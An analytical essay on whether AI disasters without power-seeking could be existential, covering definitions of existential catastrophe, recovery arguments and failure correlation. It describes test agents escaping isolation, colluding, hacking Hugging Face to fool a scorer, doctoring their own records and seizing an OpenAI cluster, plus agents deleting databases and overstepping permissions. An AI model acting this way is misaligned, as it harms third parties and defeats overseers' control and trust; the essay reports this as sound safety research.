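# Can an AI Catastrophe Be Existential if the AI Does Not Seek Power?

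## AI disasters without power-seeking, and what makes a catastrophe existential

Research on the worst outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI) has dealt mostly with AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from humanity and keep it against human resistance. A takeover would be hard to reverse because the AI systems would work to keep control. But an AI system could also cause a disaster without seeking control. It might do enormous damage while carrying out some ordinary task, and then stop or let people switch it off. The survivors would have to rebuild, but no AI would oppose them. Could they always recover, or would some of these disasters still do permanent harm? The question involves two distinctions, between seeking power and merely doing harm, and between a catastrophe from which humanity recovers and one from which it does not.

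### Power-seeking and recklessness

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep influence over people and resources beyond what a system's designers meant it to have. This usage follows *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith also requires that the behaviour come from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it mispredicted a share price does not meet this condition, because its objective was still the one its owner wanted.

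His example of harm without power-seeking is an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may come to serious harm, yet the system has not tried to gain more control. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to get more processing capacity, or if it resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it.

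An AI can come to seek power even if nobody designs it to value power. Money, computing resources and continued operation help with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands its situation has a reason to acquire them. Carlsmith calls this hypothesis instrumental convergence. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI players at hide-and-seek. The players earned rewards only for hiding or finding, but they still learned to take movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. He treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false for particular systems. Training might produce an AI with faulty goals whose plans never involve seeking power.

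A reckless agent is an AI that pursues its task in ways its developers would forbid, with little regard for harm, but does not aim to gain lasting power. The word "lasting" matters because a reckless agent may well take whatever it needs along the way, as several hundred appear to have done in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test. It intended each agent, a running copy of a model that plans and acts over many steps, to work alone and without the internet. But without being told to by any human, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts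 AI models and datasets.

The fullest evidence on the agents' motive comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents believed that the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by other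 means. Early commentary, such as *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, had instead assumed that the AI was after the answer key.

The belief was false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check and that the operation did not improve the agents' scores.

METR also tried to quantify the agents' motives. It had an AI model sort 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour by their main reason for joining. The model classified about 60 as trying to understand the scorer or get at its code, and about 30 as looking for solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check the sorting closely and warn that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. The disagreement matters little for the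 question of power, since both motives end when the test ends.

It is harder to say whether these agents sought power. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems, and the agents did all three. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the group. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. METR did not study those last six days.

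By the letter of the definition, then, the agents sought power for more than a week. But they seem to have had no aim that extended beyond the test. When their access to Hugging Face stopped working, some agents noted this and waited, and one told the others. They put great effort into doctoring their own records to fool the automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from humans. "Reckless" describes this behaviour fairly well. Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined in anyway. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and another continued the intrusion but held back from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the same agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

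Outside experts disagreed over the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected it, saying the system had a job to do and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour that strays far from what the developer intended, even without a malicious goal. Both descriptions of the same conduct are compatible with recklessness.

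*The Hugging Face Incident* raises a more serious doubt. If instrumental convergence holds, a reckless agent with enough ability might discover that controlling people is the surest way to finish its task, and the case would then be one of takeover. In the best-known thought experiment about misaligned AI, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips, and it too is just doing its task. Calling an AI reckless therefore describes only how it behaves at a given level of ability and in a given situation, and a more capable successor with the same goals might behave differently.

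The damage was small. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI later added that the agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken limited private data. Hugging Face closed the gaps, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. For comparison, Carlsmith's rough marker for a high-impact failure is more than a trillion dollars of damage.

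Hobbhahn remarked that OpenAI was fortunate the breach hit another AI company and not ordinary people. Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI also took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. The incident is good evidence that reckless agents exist and can act together in large numbers, but it is no evidence that they can cause a catastrophe.

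### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he changed the second half of the definition to refer to humanity's potential for desirable future development, so that survival alone would not be enough to avoid an existential catastrophe.

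The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By potential he means all the futures still open to humanity, including those that nobody yet knows how to reach. Carlsmith uses Ord's definition, and so does this report.

Each version depends mainly on whether the loss is permanent, and only secondarily on the number of deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. He reasoned that the survivors of the first war might continue civilisation for a very long time, while the second war would rule out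 any such future.

An existential catastrophe can take three forms. The simplest is extinction, the death of every human being, which is very hard to cause. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live all over the world in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill them all. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why shelter, distance and adaptation would fail everywhere.

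The second form, unrecoverable collapse, leaves people alive. A collapse is the loss of industry, large-scale government and long-distance trade across most of the world, and it is unrecoverable if the survivors never regain an advanced civilisation. A society that took a thousand years to rebuild would still have recovered, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies. Those thousand years would be appalling for everyone who lived through them, but the collapse would not be existential under these definitions.

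In the third form, permanent disempowerment, humanity survives, possibly in comfort, but loses its influence over its own long-term course with no realistic way to regain it. AI takeover is the obvious route. Carlsmith treats the claim that this outcome would be existential as a separate premise that needs its own defence, not as true by definition. Ord's third category is wider and covers any "unrecoverable dystopia", including one that human rulers impose. The wider category matters for disasters without power-seeking because people could build an order that nobody can later undo, even if no AI is in charge afterwards.

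A global catastrophe is severe harm on a world scale, whether or not it is permanent. Every existential catastrophe is also a global one, but some global catastrophes, such as the Black Death, are not existential. The plague reached Europe in 1347 and killed a quarter to a half of the continent's people within about six years, by common estimates, though some estimates are higher. Europe's population did not regain its earlier size until around the sixteenth century. Yet kingdoms, universities, trade and the Church all continued. The plague did not even cause a collapse in the sense above, and within two centuries Europeans had the printing press and were crossing oceans.

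The same proportions today would mean as many as four billion deaths, far more than in any disaster on record. About as many people would survive as were alive in the mid-1970s, which is enough, on numbers alone, to run an advanced civilisation.

The Black Death shows that mass death need not have permanent effects, but it is a poor guide to a disaster that ruins the land or strikes a society that cannot feed itself without machines. The plague killed people but left their fields, tools and buildings intact. Most Europeans of the time lived off the land around them and did not depend on distant factories or power stations. The worst of the epidemic also passed without anyone having to stop it.

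### Which disasters count

The disasters discussed here begin with an AI failure, in which a system does something its developers did not intend. Human decisions may also contribute. If an AI cyberattack led one government to retaliate against another, the resulting war would still count, because the events leading to it began with an AI failure.

This category excludes deliberate misuse. A person who sets out to kill millions with the help of AI could still have that goal after losing the AI, so someone would again be causing the damage on purpose. The category also excludes a slow handover of authority to AI systems, since that need not involve an acute disaster from which to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat misuse and gradual disempowerment as pathways with their own causes.

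For the pathways that do involve a disaster, they set out a sequence: a hazard has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails too. They insist that every step needs its own argument, because evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for the first two steps, though its effects were mild.

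## The argument that humanity can recover when no AI holds on to power

A catastrophe is existential only if humanity never recovers from it. The recovery argument is that humanity would almost always recover from an AI disaster that involved no power-seeking, because no agent would be working to keep the damage in place. The idea goes back to a short passage in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking, where he explains why he focuses on it rather than on other AI failures.

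### Carlsmith's contrast with nuclear contamination

The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain but, as Carlsmith points out, it is not trying to spread and is not more intelligent than the people dealing with it. An AI that sought power could watch how people responded and work against them.

Carlsmith argues that AI systems that do not seek power may do a lot of harm, but the power they already have limits how much, and they will not try to keep that power when people move to stop them. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it became existential.

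Carlsmith's conclusion is cautious. He calls power-seeking the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, which leaves room for other routes. He is also describing systems that do not seek power, so it is true by definition that they will not try to hold on to it. People might still fail to stop such a system because it acted too fast or ran in too many places. And Carlsmith is writing about catching the problem early, while the recovery argument also has to cover the case where people catch it late, after billions of deaths.

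The point about limited power applies better to some systems than others. The grid controller in Carlsmith's example can harm only the towns it supplies, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face gained more and more access as they went. A reckless agent can harm only what it can reach during its task, and a more capable agent can reach more.

In a footnote, Carlsmith concedes that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that turn whatever they touch into copies of themselves) resemble a power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does. He sets them aside because they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. But the concession matters for whether humanity can recover, because a pathogen, unlike decaying radioactive material, can multiply and can evolve to get around people's immunity without planning. If an AI failure released a pathogen,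 switching off the AI would not end the epidemic.

### Which failures people can learn from

In a later essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith discusses the common worry that people must get AI alignment (giving AI systems the aims they are meant to have) right on the "first critical try" because they cannot learn from failure. He agrees that nobody can learn from an existential failure, by definition, but says that people do learn from lesser ones. For example, they could catch an AI attempting a takeover and study what went wrong. He adds that people get some hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by working first in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one.

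Carlsmith ties the phrase to the moment when AI systems first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on the AI systems not choosing to try. He describes four versions. A single agent might be able to take over alone, or a group might by coordinating. Agents that each sought power separately might also overwhelm humanity between them, either quickly or over a long period. Carlsmith thinks the slow version is easier to prevent than the fast one, because people can deal with one escaped agent before the next appears. People may regain full control between two escapes six months apart, but a gap of a few days might not be enough.

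All four versions involve AI systems that seek power. A reckless agent does not, so its failures seem to be warning shots, limited failures that reveal a danger while people still have time to act on it. But Carlsmith's point about timing still applies. Several reckless disasters within a week could overwhelm people who would have coped with the same disasters spread over ten years.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also argued in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) that if AI progress is gradual, people will probably see mild versions of a safety problem before extreme ones. He expected important systems to go wrong in ways that do not destroy the world, and thought people should have noticed any fundamental flaw by the time AI runs much of the economy. He did not think noticing a problem was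 enough to solve it, and gave climate change as an example of a danger that people saw coming and still have not dealt with adequately.

One of Carlsmith's illustrations shows why a reckless disaster need not be a warning shot. He imagines a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano. All the evidence suggests the experiment is safe, but in his example it somehow triggers an eruption that causes human extinction, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Carlsmith uses this to show that a critical try is no cause for alarm when failure is very unlikely. But the example also has no adversary, since the scientists mean no harm and the volcano has no aims. The failure is final purely because of the size of its effects. Whether people survive a reckless agent's disaster and learn from it therefore depends on how bad the disaster is, which the agent's lack of interest in power does not settle.

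### The argument in its strongest form

The recovery argument can now be put as five premises and a conclusion:

1. **Stopping.** An AI that does not seek lasting power will not make a sustained effort to stay in operation or to preserve its effects. People can therefore stop the harm while recovery is still possible.
2. **Survival.** People live in so many places, and in such different conditions, that enough of them would survive to carry on.
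3. **Rebuilding.** The survivors would regain an advanced civilisation, since they would keep some knowledge and materials and no AI would be trying to prevent them.
4. **Correction.** The rebuilt world could recognise and correct its mistakes, including the one that led to the disaster, since no AI would have permanent control over it.
5. **Definition.** A disaster followed by all of this does not destroy humanity's long-term potential.

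*Conclusion:* an AI disaster without power-seeking is very unlikely to be existential, however many people it kills.

The conclusion is "very unlikely" rather than "never" because a single conceivable counterexample would refute "never", and the supervolcano is already one for disasters in general.

Much of the argument's force comes from how demanding a condition permanence is. The survivors do not have to recover quickly, or at the first attempt. Suppose that in any given century they have a chance *q* of recovering. The chance that they have still not recovered after *n* centuries is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as long as *q* stays above some fixed minimum. An AI in control could hold *q* near zero for as long as it lasted, whereas survivors without one would have another chance every century.

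This reasoning assumes that the survivors' chance *q* of recovering in each century does not fall towards zero as books rot and skills disappear, and that the survivors do not die out before they recover. If they face a chance *h* of extinction in each century, and both chances are small, the probability that they ever recover is about *q*/(*q* + *h*). Even a slow recovery is therefore likely to happen if extinction is much less likely than recovery in a typical century. If the two are about equally likely, the probability of recovery is only about half.

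In the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) gave the argument some indirect support. He examined three ways AI might affect the very long-term future: by making countries less stable and so leading to war or collapse, by locking in certain institutions or values, or by causing accidents with lasting consequences. He had doubts about all three. A mid-sized war by historical standards might make little difference to the distant future, so instability would have to be extreme to matter on that scale. He also found few historical decisions whose effects had lasted even for centuries, with the major religions as perhaps the clearest exceptions.

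Garfinkel observed that the published case for worrying about AI accidents rested mainly on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and on essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The typical story resembled the paperclip thought experiment, in which one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other. Garfinkel objected that such sudden jumps in ability might not be plausible and that such thought experiments were weak evidence. More importantly here, the standard "accident" was itself a takeover, and hardly anyone had argued in detail that an AI accident could do permanent harm without one.

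That silence is only weak evidence for the recovery argument, because it may mean that few people had looked. Garfinkel said that his doubts were not decisive and that the risks from instability had received very little research. Two years later he told Lempel and colleagues that once AI systems do most of the world's work, their failures could become catastrophic or "really hard to come back from". He also thought that nuclear weapons have made a war between great powers more likely to do permanent damage. Neither danger requires an AI that wants power.

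### Four links and their probabilities

The first four premises form a chain. The harm has to stop, enough people have to survive, they have to rebuild, and the rebuilt world has to correct its course. If any link fails, the disaster is existential. So the chance that a disaster is existential is one minus the chance that all four links hold:

P(existential, given the disaster) = 1 − P(stop) × P(survive) × P(rebuild) × P(correct)

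Each of the four probabilities assumes that the earlier links have held:

- P(stop) is the chance that the harm stops while recovery is still possible, given that the disaster has happened.
- P(survive) is the chance that enough people survive to continue, given that the harm has stopped.
- P(rebuild) is the chance that the survivors regain an advanced civilisation, given that enough of them are alive.
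- P(correct) is the chance that the rebuilt world can find and fix its mistakes, given that it has rebuilt.

For the formula to be exact, harm must count as "stopped" once it no longer threatens the survivors' future, even if some of it lingers, like contaminated land that people can avoid. The rebuilding link must also count as holding if civilisation never collapsed, as it did not after the Black Death.

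The probability of recovery cannot be higher than that of its least likely stage, so a disaster is probably existential if even one stage is unlikely to succeed. Even if each of the four stages has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of permanent loss is nearly one in five, so confidence in each stage does not justify the same confidence in recovery as a whole.

The four links are surely not independent, so multiplying their probabilities is legitimate only because each one takes the earlier links into account. A disaster that barely leaves enough people alive will probably also have wrecked the ports, power stations and archives that they would need. An estimate of P(rebuild) therefore has to describe the survivors of that particular disaster, because a figure for survivors in general could be far too optimistic. Sienicki and Sienicki define separate probabilities of avoiding extinction,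 irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment after a catastrophe, and warn that one cannot generally multiply the three, because the outcomes overlap and share causes.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a precedent for dividing the problem into stages. It describes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough to survive if both fail. The four links mostly subdivide the resilience layer, though stopping the harm is partly a matter of response. The paper covers only extinction, so its scheme has no counterpart to the correction link, and a world that rebuilt under a permanent tyranny would count as having survived.

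Sienicki and Sienicki put the whole of recovery into one number, Q, the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once a catastrophe has occurred. It corresponds to the product of the four links. The risk that a catastrophe happens and ends in permanent loss is then

P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q).

They keep a separate term for existential outcomes that involve no catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence. They give no numbers for any of these quantities, and they point out that the identity does not show that the catastrophe caused the permanent loss, so that causal claim needs a further explanation.

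The formula also implies that Q can fall while the world becomes safer. Suppose that better shutdown procedures prevent most of the slow AI disasters, from which people would have recovered anyway. The few disasters that still happen will tend to be fast and severe, so any given catastrophe will be more likely to be existential, and Q will fall. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise considering Q together with the probability of catastrophe, rather than treating it as a measure of safety by itself.

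### Other ways in which damage can become permanent

The recovery argument starts from the premise that no agent would be making the damage last. But that removes only one cause of permanent damage and leaves at least four others.

Extinction is permanent whether or not the AI seeks to stay in power, so the recovery argument depends on some people surviving. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that some communities go for months without outside contact and that others have several years' worth of stored food. The review *Extinction of the human species* rates extinction from threats that humans do not cause as extremely unlikely. It finds far more uncertainty about threats that humans create, and treats the plausibility of extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage as unclear. This evidence supports the recovery argument but does not prove that some people would survive,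 especially in a disaster involving new technology. Recovery also requires enough survivors, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a surviving population can be too small to last.

Damage can also sustain itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow for a process with so much momentum that people can do nothing about it. Such a process does not need intelligence, and could be a spreading pathogen or a self-reinforcing environmental change. Sienicki and Sienicki add that one action by an AI system may have lasting consequences even if the system never runs again. Switching it off might prevent new harm without stopping what it had already set in motion. The argument therefore conflates being able to stop the AI with being able to stop the harm.

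The survivors might also lack the means to rebuild, even if nothing opposed them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes could kill the same number of people but lead to very different futures if only one left knowledge and the capacity for reconstruction intact. Even a society that still had its engineers, machines and manuals might be unable to bring them together where they were needed.

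Finally, even if no AI holds on to power, human rulers might do so and keep a bad state of affairs in place. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that well-functioning institutions may be rarer and more fragile than they look, and that after serious damage they might not return soon enough in a form that people would want. History gives some reassurance about the very long run. Garfinkel's example was ancient Egypt, a dominant power for thousands of years whose culture now has little influence on the world. But he also suggested that values and institutions written into software could be much more stable than traditional ones. If so, an AI with no ambitions of its own could help a human regime last far longer than any in the past.

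Permanent harm might even come about without any one party intending it. The essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single human or automated agent causing it. The stories show that this outcome is conceivable, though not how likely it is. They count against the assumption that lasting harm must be caused by a single agent.

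The argument also overlooks other AI systems, which might seek power even if the one responsible for the disaster does not. In his essay on first critical tries, Carlsmith suggests that a war, natural disaster or other breakdown of order could make a grab for power more attractive to many AI agents at once, because it would be more likely to succeed. A reckless agent could cause such a breakdown, and the disaster could then end in an AI takeover even though it didn't begin as one. To rule this out, the argument must assume that no AI takes advantage of the aftermath, which is a much stronger assumption than that one system was merely reckless.

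The absence of a power-seeking AI strengthens some links in the argument more than others. It helps a great deal with stopping the catastrophe, because people can learn what works without an opponent that adapts to them. It also protects whatever the survivors rebuild from deliberate destruction, and it removes one candidate for permanent ruler. It helps much less with survival. An AI that wanted everyone dead might hunt down the last survivors, and a reckless one would not, but a sufficiently lethal pathogen would be just as deadly whichever AI released it.

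### Which premises need evidence

The last premise, that a disaster with a full recovery is not existential, is true by definition. The stopping premise is partly true by definition, since an AI that does not seek lasting power will make no lasting effort to keep it. Whether a particular AI fits that description and whether people could stop it in time are empirical questions. The other three premises are entirely empirical. Survival depends on biology, food and geography; rebuilding depends on resources and skills; and correction depends largely on politics. Studying an AI's motives reveals very little about any of these.

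Sienicki and Sienicki's demand for separate evidence at every step therefore also applies to the claim that humanity would not recover. Someone who predicts permanent loss has to explain why every realistic path to recovery would stay blocked. Showing that the damage would be immense or last for centuries is not enough, and even a very low estimated chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible.

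This standard rules out many quick arguments that a disaster would be existential, but it applies just as strictly to quick arguments for recovery. Anyone who expects humanity to rebuild has to explain how survivors would feed themselves and restart industry, and the absence of anyone to stop them does not explain this. Past disasters are not enough evidence on their own because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, humanity's survival of them does not guarantee that it would survive the next.

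Nobody can run an experiment on the collapse of civilisation, so direct evidence will always be limited. Sienicki and Sienicki propose studying smaller, observable steps, such as how quickly institutions react to a failure and how well they restore essential services. Recovery exercises and local incidents can provide some of this evidence, but applying it to the whole world requires assumptions about what would survive and which systems would fail together. A city that loses power can usually get repair crews and spare parts from elsewhere. After a global collapse, no outside help would be available, so the speed of local recoveries probably makes global recovery look easier than it would be. For the stopping premise, however, AI incidents already provide some relevant measurements, such as the week or so OpenAI took to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

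## How far the harm can spread before the AI is stopped

OpenAI's week-long delay in tracing the Hugging Face break-in did little harm, because the agents could reach little that mattered. A system running a national power grid could do far more in a week. A rough formula separates what decides the total:

harm ≈ (copies that fail) × (harm per copy per hour) × (hours until people stop them) + (harm done by stopping them)

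The formula leaves out damage that continues after the AI is shut off. An AI without ambitions will not deliberately copy itself or delay its own shutdown, as the stopping premise of the recovery argument assumes, but any term in the formula could still be large.

### Access and speed

The harm that one copy can do in an hour depends mostly on what people have connected it to. The Loss of Control Playbook, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, divides this into deployment context (the job and its setting), affordances (the tools and resources within reach) and permissions (what the system may do with them). A malfunction would be far more dangerous in an AI that helps an army select targets than in one that transcribes its old documents. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access its task requires. They doubt that these limits will last, because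 they expect competition to push companies and governments to connect more capable systems to more things. If they are right, the maximum harm a copy can do in an hour will rise over time.

Agents also do things that their users never authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a test of harmless programming tasks, and in one task three of four agent products deleted an old configuration file. A review of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), gives the results of about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs when the instructions did not spell out what it was allowed to do, and in 0.0 per cent when they did. In practice, such an agent is therefore limited by what the software lets it do, which may be much more than its user had in mind.

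An AI that is willing to be switched off can still do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, which runs a platform for rental businesses, along with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the founder also blamed the cloud provider, because its interface wiped the backups once the database was gone. Nobody could have noticed the mistake and intervened within nine seconds, so only a safeguard already in place, such as a backup the agent could not access, would have helped.

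Some automatic safeguards work at that speed. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) recounts. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading helped to end the fall. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests circuit breakers for other systems in which AI could set off cascading failures, including power grids and supply chains. But physical damage to these systems, such as a burnt-out transformer, can't be reversed within minutes the way a fall in share prices can.

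### Random errors and shared errors

Companies run many copies of the same model at once, so it matters whether the copies fail separately or together. Suppose 10,000 copies are at work and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day, and a day with more than 25 failures comes about once in 150 years. People can deal with ten failures while the other 9,990 copies keep working.

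Now suppose all the copies share one flaw, and some event triggers it on one day in a thousand. On average, nothing happens for two or three years, and then all 10,000 fail at once. The long-run average is still ten failures a day, but a whole country could lose its services in an afternoon.

Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. If *N* copies each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

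*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

If the copies in this example fail independently, the daily number of failures typically differs from ten by about three. A correlation of just 0.01 between copies raises that difference to about 32. Even a slight tendency to fail together can therefore matter more than the failure rate of any single copy.

However, independence makes a disaster less likely only if the disaster requires many failures at the same time. When one failure is enough, independence is worse. If every copy controlled something that could start a war, at least one of 10,000 independent copies would almost certainly fail on any given day, while the shared flaw would cause failures on one day in a thousand.

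Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI models' error is random. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error. A model that chooses the same wrong answer every time has high bias, and one that chooses a different answer each time has high variance. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the errors are all consistent and 1 if they are all inconsistent.

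They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are now well behind the best models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, answering questions about safety, and fixing real software. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

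Errors became more random the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This was the clearest result, and it held for every task and model, as well as between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed about as random or became more so, though this last trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to move towards it reliably.

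Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because many of its actions are irreversible.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. This forecast supports the recovery argument in one respect, since a system that cannot stick to a goal is unlikely to resist shutdown for long, but a meltdown can happen without prolonged resistance.

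Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that error-incoherence measures only the random share of a model's error and is a poor measure of danger. If a model's total error falls from 0.20 to 0.02 while the random share rises from 50 to 90 per cent, its errors become more "incoherent" even though the random and systematic parts have both shrunk. The measure also does not account for the consequences of the remaining errors. A rare but consistent error in a very capable system might be worse than any number of random ones. Another critic doubted that long reasoning causes the randomness, because some questions may allow more answers that a long argument can make plausible.

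The first objection seems right. Hägele and colleagues say that they care about what errors look like rather than how often they occur, and that their method needs tasks with well-defined targets. So the study provides some evidence about whether failures will be scattered, but almost none about how bad they will be.

*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, an essay on the same forum, argues that the result is more worrying than the study suggests. An agent may lose track of a safety-relevant fact during a long task, never look for it, or know it and still choose wrongly. The essay predicts that the first problem causes most of the measured incoherence, and proposes testing this by repeating the fact just before the decision. If that is right, the errors are less scattered than they look, because copies doing similarly long tasks would all tend to forget such facts.

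Hägele and colleagues also say that their forecast could fail where developers train a model towards the wrong objective. They believe their own tasks had well-chosen objectives, but they worry that elsewhere this mistake will come to dominate as greater capability removes the other errors. Every copy of the model would then have the same fault. Something similar happened on a small scale at Hugging Face, when hundreds of agents acted on the same false belief about a scorer.

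Using models from several companies helps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' answers were more correlated with one another than with the truth, especially among larger models and models from the same company. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The papers disagree about how much a shared developer matters, but both found more correlation among stronger models. One likely cause is overlapping training data, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) mentions along with similar designs and training methods. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial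 Robustness* (2026) warns that this can pass on exploitable defects unnoticed. It is still unknown whether correlated errors would cause the same trouble in hospitals or power grids as in simulated markets.

### Bounded misalignment

People cannot watch 10,000 copies at once, so other AI systems will do much of the monitoring. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a reason to think this could work. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures remain related to the task they were given. A model may misread the task, follow its wording too literally, or break common-sense limits to finish it, but it does not pretend to do one thing while secretly working towards another.

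If Barak is right, a model doing a job and a model monitoring it share no hidden goal, so they have no reason to collude, and adding monitors improves the chance of catching a failure. He also notes that current models can carry out long plans. One OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with reasoning that took 125 pages just to summarize. As far as anyone can tell, this ability to plan has not led models to scheme.

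Barak uses "bounded" to describe a model's aims, not the damage it can cause. He warns that bounded misalignment "may well lead to extremely harmful outcomes" as people deploy AI in higher-stakes settings. He also admits that he has not defined the term precisely or shown that it covers most current failures, and he does not claim that misalignment will stay bounded in more capable models.

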